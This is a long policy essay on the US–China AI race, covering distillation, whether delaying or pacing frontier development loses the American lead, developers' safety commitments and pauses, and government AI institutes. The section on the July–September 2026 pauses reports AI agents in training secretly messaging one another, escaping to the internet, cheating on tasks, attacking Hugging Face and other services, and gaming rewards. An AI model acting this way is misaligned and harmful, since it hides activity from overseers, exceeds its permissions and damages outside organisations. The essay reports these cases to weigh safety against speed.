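The IFP estimated how far behind China would be if it could not copy American models. ChinaTalk reports that it put the gap at about 13 months, based on America's 16-to-1 advantage in computing power and how AI capabilities have improved with computing power in the past. The IFP then used evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 months. That leaves a gap of about 6.5 months, close to the one Epoch measured.

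A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Distillation is therefore worth two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Distillation can teach a model a great deal. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its best one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent, Hindustan Times reports. Chinese companies also copy new models quickly. MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within a day of its release, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that without distillation the gap could almost double, which is close to the IFP's result.

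According to ChinaTalk, the IFP's estimate is too low because Chinese laboratories also gain from following in other ways, such as buying training data once it is cheaper. Followers also benefit from knowing that something can be done. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little about it was public.

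But it is difficult to say how much of China's progress comes from copying. By SCSP's figures, the Chinese frontier was about 26 index points behind the American one in September 2023, 3 behind in January 2025 and 9 behind that November. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers made real advances of their own, and that test scores cannot separate these from the gains of distillation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges governments to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict AI models because of it.

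The estimate also depends heavily on the 16-to-1 ratio. If an American laboratory has only 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese rival, as Parrack suggests, the IFP's rule implies a lead of about six months. That is roughly the observed lead, so distillation would hardly be needed to explain it. With a ratio of 9 to 1, the implied lead is about ten months, and distillation would have shortened it by three or four months. Better data on the chips each laboratory uses would help a lot, and would be easier to collect than evidence of what Chinese models learned from American ones.

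### Six months of delay and six months of pacing

Suppose that the United States is 6.5 months ahead of China and that American developers normally release a model as soon as it is ready. On January 1, they all start holding each new model back for six months while continuing to work at full speed. China's response could fall anywhere between two extremes.

At one extreme, Chinese laboratories can only improve by learning from released American models:

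1. From January to the end of June, no new American models come out. Chinese laboratories go on learning from the old ones and nearly catch up with them. By July the gap between released models is down to half a month.
2. In July, American companies begin to release the models they finished in January. Chinese laboratories soon run out of older models to learn from, and need about six months to absorb the new ones.
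3. By the middle of the following January, released American models are 6.5 months ahead again. The unreleased ones are 12.5 months ahead.

This would still be consistent with the IFP's estimate, since Chinese laboratories with no American help at all would be 13 months behind.

At the other extreme, Chinese laboratories do not need American models and keep advancing at the same speed. The gap between released models then stays at half a month for as long as the delay lasts, although American companies have unreleased models 6.5 months ahead of China's.

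Suppose instead that American developers work at half speed for a year, losing six months of progress, and release models as soon as they are ready. If Chinese laboratories depend on copying, the gap narrows to about three months of normal progress by the end of the year, then returns to 6.5 months about half a year after the Americans resume full speed. If Chinese laboratories do not depend on copying, the gap falls to half a month and stays there.

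| Lead once it has settled | China depends on copying | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| Release delay, released models | 6.5 months | 0.5 months |
| Release delay, including unreleased models | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Pacing, all models | 6.5 months | 0.5 months |

On either assumption, the release delay leaves American laboratories six months further ahead than pacing does. ChinaTalk, which expects Chinese laboratories to depend a good deal on American ones, also concludes that a delay would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it. It expects pacing to shrink the lead but not eliminate it.

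But pacing does more for safety. Delaying a release protects the public from a finished model that is dangerous, but it doesn't slow the company's development of the next one. Unreleased models can already do harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and another agent reached the internet during training. A government that fears loss of control during development therefore has a reason to accept pacing, even though it gives up more of the lead.

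Either policy could also look like a failure before it worked. Even if China depended entirely on copying, it would seem to have almost caught up six months into the delay. A government that had not expected this might well abandon the delay just before Chinese progress began to stall.

Limiting computing power is another way to pace AI development, and it may set developers back less than one would expect. By the IFP's rule, halving American developers' computing power would set them back 3.25 months, and cutting it by about 72 percent would set them back six. The six-month loss would not grow each year as long as the limit stayed at the same share of what they could otherwise use. However, the rule describes past progress, and a sudden cut might hurt more than a smaller computing budget that engineers had planned for.

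### Parrack on chips and research speed

Parrack argues that America has enough computing power to pace its AI development. He starts from the estimate that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one. More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments at once and put more AI systems to work as researchers. But research does not speed up in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that the American laboratory would work about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one with equally good models. This is close to the square root of 3.5, which fits a rule that a laboratory needs four times the computing power to double its speed.

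If that is right, an American laboratory could match its Chinese rival's speed with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety and security. Alternatively, it could use twice as much computing power for research as its rival. By the square-root rule, it would then work about 1.4 times as fast and gain roughly five months on its rival each year. So the United States could pull ahead again even if it let China catch up while it made American models safer.

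Parrack also considers what happens if research speed matters little. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and America has 9, and each uses half a unit for research. China has half a unit left to run AI for its firms and armed forces, while America has 8.5, or 17 times as much. If three American laboratories each used half a unit for research, the ratio would still be 15 to 1. This would be a large advantage even if the two countries' models were equally good, provided that American firms and armed forces used the chips.

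He adds that careful development may avoid serious setbacks, since OpenAI has already lost weeks to months to failed training runs, pauses and a cancelled release. That seems a fair argument for slowing down a little, but the time saved would hardly make up for a year's slowdown.

Parrack's argument and the IFP's estimate are hard to reconcile. In the IFP's estimate, a country with more chips is a fixed number of months ahead, and both countries advance at the same speed. In Parrack's argument, the country with more chips advances faster, so its lead should keep growing until it chooses to slow down. The record since 2023 fits the IFP's version better, because the American lead has gone up and down rather than growing steadily. Parrack could reply that copying has kept China close, and that computing power will matter more once AI systems do more of the research. The first reply is plausible,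 but it means the chip advantage is less secure while China can copy.

### What could make a slowdown cost more

Parrack's comparison of single laboratories would be misleading if China pooled its chips. Four Chinese laboratories of equal size, combined into one project, would have slightly more computing power than the leading American laboratory. The United States could pool its chips too, but its companies compete fiercely and might be slow to agree. Hindustan Times reports that each of America's technology giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined, so Google, which builds its own frontier models, would presumably stay ahead of a pooled Chinese project. A developer that has to rent its chips might not. Beijing has so far made no serious attempt at pooling.

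A failure of export controls would be more serious. If the American advantage in computing power fell from 16:1 to 2:1, the lead from computing power alone would shrink from 13 months to about three, and a six-month slowdown could put China ahead. The controls already have gaps. CFR notes the White House's claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, and 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards just under the legal limits.

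Enforcing export controls seems to work when governments try. After Malaysia began to require permits for AI chip exports, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. The controls also make computing power more expensive for Chinese companies, by about 60 percent according to an older estimate from the AI Futures Project.

Anthropic hopes that tighter controls and an end to distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The IFP's rule also provides a rough check on that range. If American companies kept their 16-to-1 advantage and distillation ended, the lead would be about 13 months. A 24-month lead would require an advantage of more than 160 to 1, so the bottom of Anthropic's range looks much more realistic than the top.

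### If distillation stops working

Delaying an American release slows China only if Chinese laboratories learn from what Americans release, and American companies are trying hard to prevent that. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes a defense that combines model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. ChinaTalk reports that testers who try to recover the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models now succeed less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent.

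If these defences hold, a six-month delay would shorten the lead in released models by the full six months. But the IFP estimates that without distillation the lead would grow to about 13 months, so a six-month delay would leave about seven, the same as today. China would keep what it had already learned, and the gap would take at least half a year to widen, so a government that began a long delay as soon as the defences were in place would be relying on a lead it did not yet have.

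The defences may not hold. Resellers known as transfer stations let Chinese users reach Claude through foreign addresses, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved a great deal when trained on these reconstructions. Hiding the reasoning is also less effective for programming, because the model has to edit files and run tests on the customer's computer, where the customer can record every step.

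Some people in China think their country would be better off without distillation. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. One report says he wanted to avoid angering the White House. Another paraphrases him as saying that distillation can close the gap but makes it hard to take the lead. If blocking distillation pushed more Chinese laboratories to do original research, it could lengthen the American lead for a year or two but shorten it later.

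### If AI takes over AI research

A lead of a few months could become decisive if AI systems begin to do most AI research. Suppose this makes research four times as fast, and the United States reaches that point seven months before China. In those seven months, American laboratories would make as much progress as they would have made in 28 months at the old speed. If the United States had slowed down by ten months beforehand and China had not, China would reach that point three months before the United States and make a year's worth of progress in that time.

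Programming is the most important skill for automating AI research, because most of that research is software work. In ChinaTalk's view, it is also where Chinese laboratories have copied the most and are closest to the Americans. MiniMax's campaign focused on programming by AI agents and accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February. The gap in the ability to automate research could therefore be smaller than a seven-month gap on general tests suggests.

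The same possibility strengthens Parrack's argument, since a country with more chips could run more automated researchers. It also strengthens the case for caution, because fast automated research would leave people less time to notice problems. Amodei's claim that a democracy can slow down only by as much as its lead therefore matters most just before research becomes automated, and nobody knows when that will be. A country that wants to slow down could do so earlier, when a month's delay would shorten its lead by only a month, or wait until the danger is clearer and risk losing much more of its lead for the same delay.

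### What would settle the dispute

The most direct test is whether Chinese progress slows when American releases do. According to AI Under Heaven, Chinese equivalents of new American models usually arrive four to six months later, so a gap in American releases should lead to a gap in Chinese ones after about the same delay. OpenAI's cancelled release was a poor test because its replacement came within two months and other companies kept launching models. A rule that made all the leading American developers wait several months would be a much better test, but the government would have to adopt it before knowing the result.

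The campaign against distillation provides a test without that risk. If the IFP is right and the defences work, the American lead should grow from about seven months to about 13, by at most one month for each month that passes. If the lead is still only seven months at the end of 2027, that would suggest that copying mattered less than the IFP thinks or that Chinese laboratories had found ways around the defences. Anthropic and OpenAI could help to show which explanation is right by publishing how much data they believe distillers still collect.

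Tom's Hardware reported in November that the gap might reach nine months. This fits the IFP's estimate but is weak evidence for it. The United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, and Zhipu reportedly postponed releases because it had fewer chips to use. Artificial Analysis, whose rankings the report cites, had also changed its methods.

Comparing Chinese companies could help show whether a loss of distillation or a shortage of chips causes them to fall behind. ByteDance rents chips abroad but has told its researchers not to distil outside models. If it keeps up with the leading American models while MiniMax and Alibaba fall behind, the loss of distillation is the more likely cause. If all three fall behind together, the cause is more likely to be the chip shortage. Researchers should make this comparison using tests with secret questions,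 because a laboratory could hide a real decline by training its models for known tests.

To check Parrack's estimate, researchers would need records from inside the American companies. They could look at how the speed of research changed when a company moved a large share of its chips from research to serving customers, and whether a fourfold cut in research chips halved that speed. The companies already have this information, and outside evaluators could report the result without revealing what the research was about.

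## How frontier developers have weighed safety against speed

Anthropic and OpenAI hold most of the records that would show how much safety work slows them down, and they have published only a few figures on how much safety work they do. Their decisions are easier to follow. In 2026 both companies paused some testing and training because of safety problems, and the timing and length of those pauses give some idea of how much speed they will give up for safety.

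### What developers spend on safety

The best-known figure for how much computing power a developer would set aside for safety comes from a promise that OpenAI apparently did not keep. In July 2023 the company set up a team to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never came close to providing the promised amount.

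The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's computing power grew tenfold over the four years, the same amount would be 2 percent of the total by the end.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives a different 20 percent figure. It estimates that monitoring models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running them. If the monitored work used 15 percent of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would use another 3 percent. OpenAI named the kinds of work it monitors but not how much computing power they use, so outsiders cannot calculate how much monitoring uses in total.

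Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to "security, reliability, and privacy" in the spring of 2026, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens more technical staff to safety and related work in the autumn, and was moving over 100 others. These figures describe transfers, some of them temporary, so they don't show what share of the company works on safety. Amodei wrote in his September essay that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but he gave no number.

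The figures also depend on what counts as safety. A broad definition can include the reliability and privacy engineers that any large online service needs. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, counted only people working on the safety of human-level AI, and estimated that their number at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to 16. The same company could report hundreds of safety staff under the broad definition and a dozen under the narrow one. Because the companies chose their own definitions and did their own counting, these numbers are a poor basis for ranking them.

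No Chinese developer seems to have published a comparable figure. Zhipu and 15 other companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but by Anthropic's count most leading Chinese laboratories had still published no safety test results a year later. Their spending isn't necessarily low, since Chinese law requires developers to test and register their models, which must take some staff and money.

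### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a stronger promise than OpenAI in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy defined safety levels by how dangerous a model could be and listed the safeguards each level required. If a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training or withhold the model until they were. The rule applied whatever competitors did, although Anthropic kept the right to revise it if other developers did not make similar commitments.

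The new version of the policy removed the automatic pause. Anthropic would now hold back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, and to move towards outside review.

Competition was a large part of Anthropic's reason for the change. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", in an interview quoted by Frontier Voices. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also had practical reasons, since tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, and one company might not be able to defend its models against the most capable states without government help. Anthropic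 was in a dispute with the Pentagon that month over limits on military use, but it did not cite the dispute as a reason for the change.

Under the old rule, a pause was worthwhile whatever rivals did, which is the strong sense in which safety and competitive interest can coincide. A pause is worthwhile under the new rule only for a developer whose competitive position allows it. Kaplan's argument concerns Anthropic's position rather than the American lead, so it would apply even if China had no AI industry.

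A rule that applies only to a clear leader offers the least protection in a close race, when it would be most useful. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind, and the new policy allows Anthropic to do much the same. Chris Painter of the nonprofit METR told TIME that the change was a shift into "triage mode", and he worried that danger could grow gradually without any one moment setting off alarms. In Anthropic's defence, a promise that a company would probably break under pressure is worth little, and regular risk reports can give outsiders information that the old promise did not.

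### The pauses of July to September 2026

From May, AI agents in OpenAI's training runs found unauthorised ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one of the company's teams saw some of this in late May. But the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant the messages were. They repaired the affected system, which erased the messages, and restarted a set of cybersecurity tests. The agents soon found another way to communicate.

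From July 11 to 13, agents in those tests attacked Hugging Face. They had become stuck on very difficult tasks and were mostly looking for ways to cheat. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's research network. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20.

OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then restored them one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and product work continued. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini,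 2026).

On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a different unreleased model, had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra had not taken part in the attack, but Axios reports that OpenAI's rules required the company to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. On September 1, four days after the large training run restarted, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards were good enough for release.

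OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside tester's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal tests, and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

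In September, a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during the pause.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long | What happened next |
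|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Training resumed with closer monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | The run restarted under stricter security rules |
| OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development and release | Several weeks | Release began on September 3 |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | About a month at most | Tests had resumed by August 31 under new rules |
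| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Most had resumed by August 31 |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Work resumed on October 1 with tighter limits on internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | A successor came out nearly two months later |

### What the failures cost the developers

The failures slowed OpenAI down. Its two training pauses took up 25 of the 73 days between July 20, when it discovered its role in the attack, and October 1. It also had to quarantine the model mainly responsible for the attack and move staff to security work. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The lost training time probably mattered far more than this expense, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI and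 Anthropic together take in about $12 million an hour, based on Epoch AI's estimate of their yearly revenue.

It is harder to say how much of the delay the attack caused. According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and it would have had to slow Astra's development anyway. The September pause is a clearer case because OpenAI stopped training in direct response to an escape.

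A company that cared only about speed would compare the time it lost with the time better precautions would have taken. Suppose monitoring covered half of a developer's research computing and increased the computing power needed for that half by 20 percent. The same research would then need 10 percent more computing power overall. By Parrack's rule that a laboratory needs four times the computing power to double its speed, research would slow by nearly 5 percent, or about 17 days a year. If monitoring covered everything, the loss would be about 32 days a year.

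OpenAI's 25 days of pauses fall between those two figures. On this rough estimate, broad monitoring delays a developer about as much as the failures did. The comparison probably makes monitoring look more worthwhile than it is, since some research continued during the pauses and many years might pass without a serious incident. Self-interest therefore gives a developer some reason to take broad precautions, but it may not be enough.

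In July, OpenAI neglected a much narrower precaution. It was already monitoring many of its most advanced training runs, but not the tests that went wrong. It believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Covering those tests would have been far less of a burden than losing two weeks of training. As at Windscale, the people in charge missed a small precaution that served their main goal.

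A failure also slows a developer only if somebody notices it. OpenAI's first repair in July delayed its tests by a few days, and the company might have lost no more time than that if its agents had never reached Hugging Face. OpenAI chose to pause for 11 days, but a less careful company could have fixed the immediate fault in September and carried on. A developer that takes accidents less seriously may therefore lose less time to them.

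OpenAI's failure also slowed Anthropic, which looked for similar incidents and then stopped some of its own work. A company that has an accident therefore loses less ground to its competitor, but for the United States, one company's accident can slow two leading developers. Even if every American developer had stopped for 25 days, the lead over China would have shrunk by less than a month, and most of them did not stop.

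### What the failures cost others

OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data, though Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests. There were also intrusions at four other services. One agent took over a program belonging to a customer of Modal, another AI company, and launched later attacks from it. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

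OpenAI warned more than 100 organisations during a broad review of its models' activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In its account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI mentions the "significant cost and delays" to its own research but does not estimate the cost to anyone else.

Foreign governments can also bear some of the consequences. In the clearest case, an American company's model acted without authorisation on the live internet while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. The British government then had to explain the incident, and the institute shared responsibility because it had deliberately given the model internet access. It is unclear how many of the organisations OpenAI contacted were government bodies or outside the United States.

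An intrusion into a foreign government's systems could harm the United States in ways that a developer would not count. Officials in the other country might mistake the accident for an American attack, or might doubt that it happened without a person ordering it. The developer would lose some time and money, while the American government would face the diplomatic consequences. Those consequences are an externality even if only American interests count.

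OpenAI's repairs also helped outsiders. While testing the new defences, its agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that a great deal of web software uses. OpenAI reported the flaw, and Brotli's maintainers released a fix. The fix helps many organisations, but it does not compensate those that the agents had already broken into.

### Decisions before an incident and after one

Both companies did more after the incidents than before, but Anthropic had already made some decisions that slowed its work. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei said the company had held back the first version of Claude for about six months because of doubts about its safety. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on another model because the model had learned to game its rewards. In April, it stopped all changes to its main reinforcement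 learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them.

The transfer of 150 engineers also began in April. At the same time, Anthropic paused most work on new product features and moved some researchers to security. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* reports that the company decided around then not to release its Mythos model to the public because of the damage it might do in cyberattacks.

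None of this prevented the July incidents. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in its spring security drive, "and third-party evaluations above all". Similarly, OpenAI did not apply the safeguards on the models it sold to all its internal tests, and it believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack.

One likely explanation is that developers look first at the risks that affect their business. A model that games its rewards in training may also cheat customers, and stolen model weights can reduce sales. A dangerous model in a closed test affects neither customers nor sales, as long as the test stays closed. But Anthropic gave up sales of Mythos, so commercial motives can't explain everything it did before July.

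OpenAI's decision to slow Astra shows that a rule made in advance can have some effect. The company published the first version of its framework in 2023, long before it had a model that met the Critical threshold, and it later followed the rule. However, OpenAI judged for itself when the safeguards were good enough, and it began to release Astra less than four weeks after raising the alarm. On the day of the release, Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* concerns that a technique OpenAI had used to make Astra more efficient could make the reasoning of future agents harder to monitor. OpenAI had just made monitoring reasoning central to its new safeguards.

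OpenAI has since promised more restraint. In September, it said it would slow down or stop whenever continuing would pose "an unacceptable safety risk", but it did not say how large a risk that would be. Helen Toner, a former member of its board, thinks companies should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards and need not fix the length of a delay in advance. This lets the delay fit the problem, but commercial pressure could also shorten it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) warns that market pressure will help determine how long such efforts last, and lists four people in senior safety or ethics roles who had recently left OpenAI.

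In November, Anthropic postponed the first main stage of training for its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The summer's incidents had already shown what could go wrong, so the decision was still partly a reaction to them.

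Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead. Anthropic probably lost less time than that, because it continued its smaller research projects, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It also released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the same month, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. The delay fits Anthropic's new policy fairly well if, as Karpf says, the company was winning. A company further behind might not have done the same.

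Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to give people time to study the new model first.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14-day wait for each new generation of Claude wholly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically, that once AI began to improve itself, it would take six more generations to reach the most dangerous capabilities. The waits would then add up to 84 days, and the actual delay might be shorter because Anthropic could keep using older models for the same research. Amodei calls the wait only a "first small step" and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would total 12 to 18 months over six generations.

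### The race to the top

Amodei believes that a careful company can also make its competitors more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls this a "Race to the Top". In his account, Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff and customers then pushes other companies to adopt it. He does not mean a race to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

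His main example is hiring. When candidates say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do. He does not name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check the story.

Some public evidence supports him. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. After Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI made the same promise. Competition for staff may have contributed, but governments were also asking companies for safety policies in 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI had its own reasons to want outside evaluators after the attack on Hugging Face.

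Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, likes the hiring story but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits. His larger objection is that Anthropic tries to lead on safety while also building ever more powerful models, and its competitors follow it in both. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards fall far short of what superintelligence would require.

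Amodei admits a tension in being ahead, which gives a company more influence on safety but also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that a company further behind can still have some influence. Mowshowitz responds that if Anthropic could spread good practice from second place, it would have less reason to push the frontier forward. Amodei's answer depends on how much more influence the leader has, which he offers no way to measure.

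The two men also disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic looks good to people who think its current methods, carried out well, can make AI safe. To people who think the problem goes well beyond those methods, the outlook is grim for every developer. If they are right, it would not be enough for more developers to copy Anthropic's practices.

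Competition for customers seems to give companies less incentive to prevent internal accidents than Amodei suggests. The attack on Hugging Face did not affect OpenAI's products or its customers' data, so its customers had little reason to leave. They have more reason to care whether an agent follows instructions in their own work, and OpenAI does advertise its agents' ability to do so.

Competition for staff can also work against safety. If the most careful researchers leave one company for another, the first company may improve its practices to win them back, or it may carry on without them. Leike, who had led OpenAI's 2023 team, went to Anthropic. The move probably helped Anthropic, but OpenAI lost someone who had argued for caution.

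Investors are a newer source of pressure. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on November 19, after warning investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Its shares rose 5 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. But one day's trading is weak evidence of how investors view delays, and they might react differently if Anthropic lost its leading position because of one. Some outsiders are suspicious of the company's timing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that an earlier call for a slowdown, in June, came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares.

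So far, safety practices that slow development only a little have spread more easily than those that slow it more. Several companies published safety frameworks, but Anthropic gave up its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let in outside evaluators, but Mowshowitz says neither has given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. Hours after Amodei announced the six-week delay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI replied with a proposal for flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI should become. Such limits would be a larger restraint than a six-week delay if enforced, but the proposal did not commit OpenAI to postponing any training.

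Amodei looks to legislation rather than competition to spread the more expensive safety measures. "The only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law," he wrote, according to UA.News. He wants authorities to be able to stop a company from training or using a model that falls short of safety standards, even if the company never releases it.

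## How governments have weighed safety against competitiveness

Amodei doubts that competition will spread expensive safety measures. Governments could impose them, but few have tried. In 2025 and 2026, American, British and European politicians dropped or postponed rules on AI to help their economies, though American and British officials kept testing models for dangerous skills. One explanation is that governments keep safety measures that also improve security, such as defences against cyberattacks, biological weapons and model theft, but resist measures that limit how fast companies develop AI or what people do with it.

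Some government decisions count against the explanation. Governments have dropped measures that were clearly useful for security, and they have kept burdensome limits on speed or use that had little to do with it.

### Two institutes change their names

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after Vance, speaking in Paris, dismissed hand-wringing about safety. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government also wanted AI to speed up economic growth, and on the day it renamed the institute it announced an agreement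 with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He kept the voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but also told the centre to examine foreign models and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies.

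| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason for the new name | To focus on national security and crime | To promote innovation and resist regulation |
| Funding | About £66 million a year | Up to $10 million, set aside by Congress in 2024 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Apparently a few dozen at most |
| Tests that continued | Cyber, biological and chemical dangers, safeguards, loss of control | Cyber, biological and chemical dangers, Chinese models |

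Britain spends roughly nine times as much on its AI testing institute as Congress set aside for the American one. The difference in total spending is probably smaller, because American intelligence agencies and national laboratories also work on AI security using other budgets. Strict testing also poses less risk to Britain's own industry, since most of the companies the institute tests are American.

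Both institutes kept testing models after they were given new names. In 2025 they examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found flaws that let an attacker take control about half of the time, and OpenAI fixed them within a business day. The British institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in the agent's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have all submitted models to CAISI, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

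CAISI also tested a DeepSeek model and found it much easier to misuse than American ones. The results gave customers a reason to prefer American models, so in this case even a government that cared only about competition would have wanted the testing.

Britain's research on loss of control fits the explanation less neatly. The institute still tests models for the skills needed to copy themselves onto other computers, and the models' success rate rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. After its name changed, the institute also launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. A minister could call an escaped model a security problem, but the explanation predicts very little if officials can relabel any danger they want to study as security. It fits Britain's record on legislation better. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most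 powerful models, but in government it has repeatedly delayed them, reportedly partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results and how they protected their model weights. Trump cancelled that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, although the reports would have helped officials spot security risks and taken developers little time. The cancellation counts against the explanation that governments keep safety measures that help security and burden developers little, and oppose more burdensome ones. Trump's decision in December 2025 fits that explanation much better. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws he considered burdensome, and singled out Colorado's rules for organisations that use AI.

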